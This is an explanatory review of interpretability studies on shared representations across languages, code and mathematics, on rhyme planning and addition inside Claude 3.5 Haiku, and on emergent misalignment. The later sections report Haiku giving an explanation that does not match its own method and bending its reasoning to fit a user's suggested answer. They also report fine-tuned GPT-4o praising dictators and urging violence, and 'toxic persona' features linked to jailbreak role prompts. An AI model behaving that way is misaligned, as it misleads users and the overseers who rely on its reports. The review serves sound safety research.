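Yuan and Su also trained probes to identify the concept from texts in one form and tested them on texts in another. Accuracy ranged from 33 percent in GPT-2 XL to 60 percent in Mistral-7B, compared with 5.6 percent by chance. The probes must therefore be detecting something that the forms share, though it may not be the reasoning. The same three examples of each concept appear in every form, so a probe could use numbers that the English and Python versions share.

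Yuan and Su also looked for neurons, the individual units of the network, that respond about equally to all six forms. They set the threshold so that about a tenth of neurons would pass. In the middle layers, 20 to 23 percent passed, so these neurons are concentrated where Wu and colleagues found the most similarity between translations.

Yuan and Su then tried to isolate what the forms have in common. They averaged each concept's activations over all forms and examples, which gave 18 averages. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages vary most, and kept ten of them, whereas a full activation in these models has between 1,600 and 4,096 dimensions. Within these ten directions, the score for concept rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, close to its maximum, and the score for form fell to 0.12 or less.

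Part of this success was guaranteed, because the researchers used the concept labels to choose the directions and then scored them on the same texts. A fairer test is to leave out half the concepts, find the directions from the rest, and try to identify the concepts left out. Probes then scored 29 percent in GPT-2 XL and 36 percent in Mistral-7B, down from 53 and 71 percent on the original concepts. Both scores are still well above chance, so the directions capture something more general than the 18 concepts.

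### What happens when ten dimensions are replaced

The causal claim rests on patching. Yuan and Su ran a model on a concept in one form, the source, and again in another form, the target. They then replaced only the part of the target's activation that lies along the ten directions:

h′ = h_target + BᵀB (h_source − h_target),

where the rows of B are the ten directions. They compared the ten most probable next tokens before and after the replacement.

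| What the patch replaced | Share of the top ten tokens that stayed |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | About 99% |
| The ten concept directions | 90–96% |
| The ten directions of greatest overall variation | 60–74% |
| The whole activation | 44–56% |

Yuan and Su conclude that the concept directions carry content shared across forms, since the model can take this content from another form with little disturbance. But the output may stay the same either because the new values mean the same as the old ones or because the directions have little influence on it. Replacing the values along random directions disturbs the output even less, and nobody thinks those directions carry shared reasoning.

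Yuan and Su recognise the problem and address it with ablation, removing the ten concept directions and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. It was 0.43 in GPT-2 XL but 0.05 to 0.14 in the other four models. In those four, removing five directions that encode form had an effect 14 to 21 times as large. The concept directions therefore have some influence, but in most of the models it is slight, and that alone would keep the output stable under patching.

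A patch from a different concept would help to decide between the explanations. For example, the researchers could replace the values for modus ponens with those for the greatest common divisor. If 95 percent of the top tokens stayed the same, the directions would hardly affect the output. A sharp fall would make the high score for patches from the same concept strong evidence of shared content. Yuan and Su report no such control. Their figures are also inconsistent, because the overlap for the concept directions lies above its 95 percent confidence interval in all five models. For Mistral-7B, the overlap is 0.955 and the interval is 0.91 to 0.94.

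A more basic limitation is that each text already states its conclusion, so the model only has to predict what might follow a finished argument. Even if the missing control were added, the experiment could show that a model represents an argument's subject in the same way across forms, but not that it carries out the argument in the same way.

### Is code different because it is procedural?

When Yuan and Su replaced the whole activation, the result depended heavily on the two forms involved. These are the ranges across the five models, averaged over layers:

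| Source and target | Overlap of the top ten tokens |
|---|---|
| English to mathematics | 0.65–0.73 |
| English to Chinese | 0.27–0.50 |
| English to Python | 0.16–0.22 |
| Python to mathematics | 0.14–0.35 |

Yuan and Su argue that prose and mathematics are declarative (they state what is the case), whereas code is procedural (it lists steps to carry out). They consider this the most important division in how models represent reasoning.

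The figures for Chinese do not fit this view well. English and Chinese prose are equally declarative, yet they overlap much less than English and mathematics do. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap with Chinese is 0.27, closer to the 0.16 for Python than to the 0.68 for mathematics.

A simpler explanation is that the texts end differently. The patch goes in at the last token, where the model is preparing to write the next one, so a complete replacement also brings along the source's expectations about what comes next. The versions of modus ponens end like this:

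| Form | End of the text |
|---|---|
| English | Therefore the ground is wet. |
| French | Donc le sol est mouillé. |
| Mathematics | P ⊢ Q |
| Structured steps | Conclusion: Q |
| Python | `return q if p else None` |

A new sentence or paragraph could follow the English version or the formula. More Python would probably follow the Python version, and more Chinese would probably follow a Chinese sentence. These differences would produce low overlap for both Python and Chinese, even if the model represented the reasoning identically in every form.

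The Python version also differs in content, because it defines a function that would work for any p and q and does not assert that it is raining or that the ground is wet. The gap nearly disappears under a different measure, CKA, which compares whole collections of activations. Using CKA, Yuan and Su found a peak similarity of 0.76 to 0.83 among prose, code and mathematics, compared with 0.75 to 0.87 among the three natural languages.

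The declarative–procedural account could still be right, but testing it properly would require recipes in English and plain statements of fact in code, all ending with the same token. Yuan and Su warn that safety measures developed on English prose may fail when someone rewrites a harmful request as code. Their concern is reasonable, but the patching results provide little support for it.

### The same sums in three notations

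In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each notation, they looked for the MLP neurons whose replacement most affected the answer, and kept those that appeared in all three notations.

They then tested the shared neurons by ablation in the 8-billion-parameter model. From layer 16 onwards, they set all MLP neurons except the shared ones to their average values. With 100 to 500 shared neurons left in each layer, the model kept nearly all of its ability to add and subtract. When they removed only the shared neurons, this ability quickly broke down, whereas removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. They left the attention heads and earlier layers intact throughout, so these results concern only the late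 part of the calculation.

Naganna and colleagues also looked for calculations that a model got right in one notation, such as Python, and wrong in another, such as symbols. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, at the position where the model was about to answer. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying random neurons instead corrected almost none.

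This is much stronger evidence of sharing between code and mathematics than Yuan and Su's, because the patch turned wrong answers into right ones. It is less clear how much of the calculation the notations share. A probe could read the answer from the last position with better than 50 percent accuracy from layer 19 onwards, and the patch included those layers. The patch may therefore have transferred a finished answer that the model only had to output. At the least, the late layers can use a result from one notation when the model is answering in another.

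Sharing did not make the models equally good in every notation. In multiplication, the 8-billion-parameter model got 97 percent of the problems right in Python, 75 percent in symbols and 65 percent in words. The smallest model got 73, 21 and 48 percent. The market children in Recife similarly solved problems at the stall that they got wrong on paper. If the late neurons are the same in all three cases, the errors probably occur because the right information does not reach them. Shi reached a similar conclusion about two-step questions.

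### Separate regions and specialised features

Other researchers have concluded that models represent different kinds of text separately. In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) trained a simple classifier to tell equations from ordinary language using a model's activations. It was 100 percent accurate at every layer after the initial embedding, even though some of the equations were spelled out in words. School word problems formed another cluster, which the classifier grouped with language. Kisako and colleagues suggested that models have a separate arithmetic region for each format instead of a universal one.

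Perfect separation is weak evidence for that conclusion. The same method perfectly separated equations in digits from equations in words, and ordinary sentences from questions about numbers. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so it can record the format of a text in some and its content in others. Kisako and colleagues acknowledge that their claim needs a causal test. Naganna and colleagues ran experiments that come close to one, and found that symbols, code and word problems depend on some of the same neurons.

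Individual features can also be specific to a form. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which have a recognisable meaning. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* used this method on 688 short texts, most of them in three versions. It identified "specialist" features, which respond much more strongly to one kind of text than to others. When two forms of the same topic were compared, on average only 15 percent of the specialists found for either form in GPT-2 Small were shared by both, and 18 percent in Gemma 2 9B. About a third of the pairs of forms shared no specialists.

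These specialist features were bound to differ somewhat, because they were chosen for being distinctive. Across all features, texts on the same topic were more alike than texts on different topics, with similarities of 0.50 against 0.14 in GPT-2 Small and 0.83 against 0.70 in Gemma. But the topics were broad categories such as mathematics and conversation, so this is weaker evidence than similarity between two versions of one argument would be. In Gemma, texts grouped by topic only in the final layer, which is hard to reconcile with a common form in the middle layers.

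Zhao (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Decomposing Neural Representations and Analyzing Specialization*, makes the broadest case that general models divide their space of representations into specialised parts. Zhao compares a general model with specialist models, each trained on one kind of data, to see where the general model's activations come to resemble a specialist's. In one study of more than 60 language tasks, the early layers were similar across tasks, the middle layers rapidly took on information specific to each task, and the later layers refined it.

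Zhao sees tasks diverge in the middle layers, where Wu and colleagues see languages converge. These findings are compatible because a sentence and its translation need much the same processing, while different tasks need different processing even when they concern the same sentence. Zhao's comparison is therefore closer to the question of availability, although its only evidence is similarity measures.

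### Programming languages and proof languages

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, had two Llama-based models translate short programs between 21 pairs of programming languages. They read the middle layers much as Wu and colleagues had done, and found activations close to English words and programming language keywords. They then looked for neurons specific to each of 11 programming languages and English. Most of these neurons were in the lowest layers, while those exclusive to a single programming language tended to be near the top. They could not identify neurons specific to some programming languages because those languages were so closely aligned with the others.

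This arrangement fits the hub hypothesis, with specialised processing at both ends and common content in between. But programming keywords such as "return" and "while" are English words, so some of the closeness to English reflects how people designed the languages. Yuan and Su also cite findings of smooth transfer between programming languages, which they take to show that procedural representations are consistent with one another.

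Formal mathematics provides a harder test. Lean, Isabelle, HOL Light and Metamath are *proof assistants*, programs that check mathematical proofs, and each has its own notation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tried to match problems stated in Lean to the same problems in the other three, after removing names, comments and proofs. For each Lean statement, they ranked all the candidates by similarity. The score is the average of 1/rank for the correct match, so 1 is perfect and a correct match in second place counts as 0.5.

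The simplest method compared the written text. Another compared the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B. A third used sparse features and weighted rare ones more heavily by multiplying each feature by log( N / (1 + n) ), where N is the number of statements and n is the number in which the feature appears.

| Lean matched with | Written text | Raw activations | Weighted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.961 |
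| HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.898 |
| Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.661 |

Raw activations worked well for Isabelle, whose notation resembles Lean's, but for the other two they did worse than a comparison of the text. The weighting made most of the difference. Without it, the sparse features scored only 0.095 for Metamath. This agrees with Yuan and Su's finding that most of an activation reflects form and only a small part reflects content, which overall similarity can easily miss.

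The results for programs were less impressive. Across seven programming languages, the weighted features scored 0.464, slightly below the 0.468 from comparing words in the text. Translated programs often keep the same variable names, so a method can find many matches without using any information about what the programs do. Yang and colleagues also did not test whether Gemma itself uses the features that made matching possible.

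### Larger models

Sharing seems to increase with model size. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the score for HOL Light rose from 0.87 to 0.94, and the score for Metamath from 0.65 to 0.74.

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) in *An approach to identify the most semantically informative deep representations* (2025). For each English sentence, they found the other English sentence with the most similar activations, then checked how highly the Spanish translations of that pair ranked for similarity. Their measure is 0 if the English activations predict the Spanish neighbours perfectly and about 1 if they predict nothing. Llama scored about 0.3 at its best layer. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 0.2 and stayed near that level through roughly half of its depth.

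These figures used the last 20 tokens of each sentence. For longer sentences, using about 50 tokens lowered DeepSeek-V3's score to about 0.05. Much of the shared content therefore lies outside the last token. Kisako and colleagues, like Yuan and Su, looked only at the last token, and both studies may have underestimated how much the forms share. But Acevedo and colleagues studied only languages and images, and similar activations for two translations do not ensure that a model can recall a fact in one language after learning it in the other.

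*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest models tested on code and mathematics. The study used six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Formal reasoning included arithmetic in digits and in words, logic, and predicting the output of Python programs. For each task, Han and colleagues estimated which MLP neurons mattered most to the answer and selected the top 0.1 percent.

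Two tasks in the same area shared 12.9 percent of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different areas. The overlap thus depended more on the kind of problem than on the notation, and code grouped with arithmetic and logic. This counts against a fundamental divide between declarative and procedural reasoning, but even related tasks relied mostly on different neurons.

Ablation confirmed the pattern. Disrupting the neurons for one task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same area by an average of 25.9 percentage points, and on tasks in other areas by 2.5. Because the neurons are separate, a model can lose one ability and keep another. When Han and colleagues disrupted the neurons for language tasks, the models made grammatical mistakes but largely kept their ability to reason. When they disrupted the neurons for physical reasoning, the models reached wrong conclusions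 in well-formed sentences. The neurons for physical and formal reasoning could still read the same fact from the residual stream, so their separation alone does not show that a fact available to one kind of reasoning is unavailable to the other.

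## A planned rhyme and a sum inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of the studies so far averaged results over many texts. Researchers can also trace, step by step, how a model answers a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their cases include a rhyming couplet and an addition problem.

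### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which trains a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the output of the model's MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a large dictionary of features, such as one for Texas or for words that rhyme with "it". The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

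With the transcoder standing in for the MLPs, the researchers can calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one. They hold attention fixed at the pattern it had on that prompt, so the contributions simply add up. If aₛ is the activation of feature s, and w(s, t) is the strength of its connection to a later feature t, then

input to t = Σₛ aₛ · w(s, t),

and t becomes active if the total passes its threshold. The sum also includes the words of the prompt and an error term for whatever the transcoder misses. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these contributions, with features as points and the products aₛ · w(s, t) as arrows. The researchers delete the weak arrows and group similar features by hand. They then test the result on the real model by suppressing or strengthening a group of features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

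In one of their examples, which takes two steps, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The second step could therefore use the result of the first. Shi's models often failed to do this with newly learned facts. But the graph also has an arrow directly from Dallas to Austin, so the correct answer came partly from a shortcut.

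Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes. The cases can therefore show that a mechanism exists in Haiku, but not how common it is. The transcoder also leaves out a good deal of what Haiku's MLPs do; its reconstruction error is about 22 percent. The graphs do not explain why an attention head attends to one word rather than another. The experiments that change Haiku's own answer are the strongest evidence, because the graphs describe the substitute model, not Haiku.

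### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after "grab it", before Haiku had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Haiku to wait until the end of the line to look for a word that rhymed and made sense, which could also have produced this couplet.

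When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the ending. In the original line, "like" set up a comparison with an animal, and the graph for "like" also contained the "rabbit" features, so Haiku had been choosing earlier words to suit the last one.

In another test, they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green". They tried this at each position in the prompt, and it affected the final word only at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line makes sense and leads naturally to its last word, but it doesn't rhyme with "light".

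The 70 percent figure measures how well the intervention works, not how often Haiku plans. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or Haiku may sometimes write without a plan.

Haiku seems to use the same representation of "rabbit" when it plans a rhyme as when it writes about pets. The "green" feature is active at the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when the word is misspelled. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), who studied the Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also think that planned-word features simply represent the word. However, a feature can be active in prose without having any effect there.

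In a more direct test, Hanna and Ameisen took features that promoted the rhyme word in some couplets before the model reached it, and added them to the activations while a model was continuing simple children's stories. The models often wrote the word, and the larger ones sometimes built a suitable phrase around it, such as "in the night". Only a few outputs contained the word, made sense and led up to the word properly, and the results depended on the strength of the intervention. Still, some features from verse can have a similar effect in prose. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports changing a planned rhyme in Claude, using the directions its method finds for single words.

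### Rhymes in other models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the Haiku experiments because the model's weights are not public, but several groups have looked for similar planning in open models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe on the activation at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word much better than a probe on the first word of the new line.

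They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the best layer of Gemma-3-27B, 63 percent of the lines took the new rhyme. With only five pairs of prompts, the true figure could plausibly be between 48 and 78 percent. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost no lines took the new rhyme at any layer. A probe could read the rhyme at the line break in these two models, but they did not rely on that information and took the sound from the last word of the first line. A researcher with only the probe would have concluded that all three models planned the same way.

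Small models seem not to plan rhymes at the line break. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) studied four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Copying the entire line-break activation at every layer from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied. Injecting a feature for a word at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Jacopin had to choose features by the words they promote, without attribution graphs, and so regards the result as a limit on Lindsey and colleagues' finding rather than a refutation.

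In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 open models and call implicit planning universal from 1 billion parameters upwards. Much of the disagreement comes from where they intervened. They could change the rhyme in every model by altering the activation at the last word of the first line, but altering it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The last word supplies the sound that the second line has to match, so altering the activation there would change the rhyme even in a model that chose the second line's final word without planning ahead.

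Their better evidence comes from the words between the first line and the rhyme. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the last word and the whole first line, and asked the model to fill in the ending. It produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt now called for a rhyme. When the researchers had steered the model towards a new rhyme as it wrote the line, it later filled in that rhyme about as often. The earlier words in the line must therefore have made the rhyme more likely.

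Hanna and Ameisen got the opposite result in a similar test. They could steer the larger Qwen-3 models to a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the models were just as likely to produce it after the original line's words as after words they had written under steering, so the new words had not made the new rhyme more likely. The steering was still on when the models chose the last word, which may have hidden any help from the earlier words.

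There is good evidence that Haiku and two Gemma models use a rhyme stored at the line break, but the evidence for the other models is poor. Model size cannot fully explain this difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than either Gemma model.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. A person using the school method would add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1 and then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku instead works along two main paths at the same time:

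| Path | What it takes from the numbers | What it combines | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | One is near 36, the other near 60 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | A final 6 plus a final 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Both conclusions are needed to pick out 95, since the next candidate ending in 5 is 85, which is further from 92. The fuller graph in Ameisen and colleagues also has a path of intermediate precision.

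The features in the third column work like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs them. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose that the first number a contributes u(a) to the total and the second number b contributes v(b), and that a single feature is supposed to detect every pair that adds up to 5. It must be active for 1+4 and for 2+3. But

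[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. The network therefore cannot compute a general feature for "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. It first needs features for narrower combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9.

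Suppressing features in the real model showed that the two paths are largely separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the last-digit path failed but the rough-size path was mostly unaffected, and Haiku answered 98. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. Using the 9 twice would explain the final 8 in the first answer, but using the 6 twice would have given a final 2 in the second.

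Arithmetic in other models looks broadly similar. Nikankin and colleagues had already described it as a "bag of heuristics", the phrase other researchers used for the network that learned Othello. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which lets them track size and remainders separately. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku's features amount to high- and low-precision versions of that method.

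### Addition where there is no plus sign

Haiku's addition heuristics are also active in texts that contain no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found many such texts that activate the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. One was a table of astronomical observations. Earlier sessions had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so Haiku predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a financial table in which a cost rose by the same amount each month.

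The best example is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 1959 to a volume's number gives its year, which is 1995 for volume 36. Haiku predicted 1995, and several features from the plain addition problem were active. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

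This is strong evidence of sharing, because the feature plays the same part in a bibliography as in a sum, and changing it produces the expected wrong answer. Unlike M., the coconut seller in Recife, who did not use the stall method on a written test, Haiku uses its method on a problem that nobody has presented as addition. But references are common in training text, so training may have connected the addition features to them specifically. The example does not show that a wholly new kind of task could use those features. Lindsey and colleagues also do not know how Haiku determines that a reference calls for addition, or which numbers to add.

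The researchers also traced the prompt `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, which is written like a line of Python. The features for 4 plus 5 push Haiku to write 9, as they would in a plain sum, but they also pass the 9 to features that multiply it by 3. Features that recognise the type of expression help determine which effect is stronger, and Haiku correctly writes 27. If the graph is right, Haiku can use the result of one calculation in another without writing it down first.

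### The explanation Haiku gave

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked Haiku for 36+59 and then asked how it had got the answer. Haiku said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for "95" in this conversation contained the same features and the same two paths as before. Haiku had described a correct way to add, but apparently not the one it had used.

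Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the two abilities develop. The training text contains many explanations of addition by people, nearly all of whom learned to carry, and a model that learns to predict this text learns to explain addition as they do. The same training also teaches the model to add, but it does so by adjusting the weights in whatever way makes the next number more accurate, and the resulting method need not resemble one in a textbook. Ordinary training does not check the explanation against the calculation. A model can therefore become very good at both while they remain unconnected, and the fluency of its explanation mainly reflects the explanations it learned from.

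Haiku can thus mention its sum, 95, in an explanation and build on it. It can also use its addition features in tables and references, but it cannot describe what those features do. Karmiloff-Smith's youngest children were similarly unable to describe how they balanced their blocks, which they did by feel. Unlike them, Haiku has a ready-made account of a different method, so its answer gives no sign that it cannot describe its own.

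Haiku may have had nothing to report, because an attention head cannot look up a method that exists only as a pattern of weights. Later attention heads could in principle read the method's intermediate results, since "near 92" and "ends in 5" are present in the activations at the equals sign, but it is not known whether Haiku can use them when it explains itself. The exchange is also a single example, and "how did you get that?" can be a request for a justification, in which case the school method is a good answer.

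Haiku's written reasoning only sometimes matches its internal steps. When it needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working out the square root of 64, as it had written. In another problem, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate, and multiply the result by 5. The prompt included the user's answer, 4. Haiku divided 4 by 5 internally and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one.

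Other models do this too. Maar and colleagues cite two studies. Turpin and colleagues (2023) nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify those answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in newer models that reason at length before answering.

### Opposites in three languages

The addition examples show sharing between kinds of text. Lindsey and colleagues tested sharing between languages more systematically by asking Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs were very similar. One group of features represents the request for an opposite, another represents smallness, and a third tracks the language. The first two lead to features for largeness, and the third determines which language Haiku answers in.

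The researchers could change each part without disturbing the others. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also taken from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. This is better evidence of a shared representation than the similarity scores Wu and colleagues reported for translations, because content taken from English produced correct answers in French and Chinese.

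The sharing is incomplete. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three final graphs. The features for largeness were also connected more strongly to English words than to words in the other languages, as if English were the default. The synonym features had to be set to six times their strength in their original prompt, so the intervention put Haiku in a state it would not normally reach.

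To find out how common such sharing is, the researchers ran Haiku on paragraphs about many subjects, together with translations into French and Chinese. If A is the set of features active in a paragraph and B the set active in its translation, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Unrelated paragraphs served as a baseline. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller Anthropic model, and the difference was largest between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. A comparison of two models cannot establish a trend, but it agrees with the results for larger models in the previous section.

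### What poetry shares with code or mathematics

Very little is known about whether planning a rhyme and computing a sum have anything in common inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues studied a couplet and a sum in the model but did not test for a connection between them. They list as an open question whether Haiku plans verse, paragraphs and code with the same mechanisms.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning in poetry and code, using Gemma-2-2B. They counted a feature as part of a plan if it promoted a word the model had yet to write. Suppressing the feature also had to remove that later word and change both the next word and at least one word in between. Given the same line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme is as good as Haiku's, but no features met the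 test, and those for "habit" mattered only at the very end.

They then took 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. They reached a clear verdict on 24, finding planning in 13 and none in 11. In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for "1" was already active several tokens before the model wrote it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and left out the sorting rule. This is weaker evidence of planning than the rhymes in Haiku, because closing the bracket early would have changed the rest of the line anyway. If the verdicts are right, a model can plan ahead in some code without doing so in a couplet.

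Models that look ahead in several tasks may use different parts for each. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering on four couplets. The same heads did little when the model chose between "a" and "an" to match the noun it was about to answer with. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that Qwen-3 uses different mechanisms to prepare for "an accountant" and for a rhyme, and they think that models learn to plan one common task at a time.

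Different mechanisms could still use the same content, but none of these studies tested whether writing poetry and writing code do. One test would be to take the "green" feature from a couplet and inject it while the model is writing a program that has to set a button's colour.

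## Training on insecure code that changed answers on other subjects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code also changed how it talked about subjects such as money and politics, which would not happen if the model kept its coding separate from everything else. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the replies did not mention them. Afterwards, GPT-4o sometimes praised dictators, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means harmful, deceptive or hostile to people.

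A second model graded the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it also made sense. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting results, but 6 percent were on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model.

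Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the insecure code when the user said it was for a security class. All of a model's tasks use the same weights, so any fine-tuning might disturb its conversation, but a general disturbance should have appeared in these two controls too. The class version contained nearly the same code and differed mainly in what the reply implied about its writer, who was helping a teacher rather than hiding a flaw from a user. Something about the writer apparently spread from coding to conversation, so the two must share at least that.

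Training on the class version has not produced fewer misaligned answers than training on insecure code in every model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the class version. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measurement, in which the first training step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the class version did.

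### Features for a kind of character

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and looked for its cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, then compared the features' average activity on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning. They took 1,000 candidates from the features whose activity had risen and *steered* the original model with each, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations.

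One feature, which Wang and colleagues called "toxic persona", controlled misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on prompts that give a chatbot a role to play to try to make it drop its rules. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The change in its activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, whether they had been trained on bad code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

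Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on insecure code then strengthens whatever makes an insecure reply more probable, including a character who would deceive a user. That character has other habits, which the model also takes on. Further training on 120 samples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment. Training on a different subject also worked, as a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 percent.

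Research on open models supports much of this account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in a model's original training and can still steer the finished model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that adding one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. They searched a million web documents for text that activated such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did, so the form of the training text matters as well as its subject.

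### One direction or several

Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a simpler approach. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its harmful answers and over its harmless ones, and subtracted:

v = mean( h_harmful ) − mean( h_harmless ).

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions in models trained on different kinds of bad advice. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and most scores were above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) note in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that the directions could also suppress misalignment across models.

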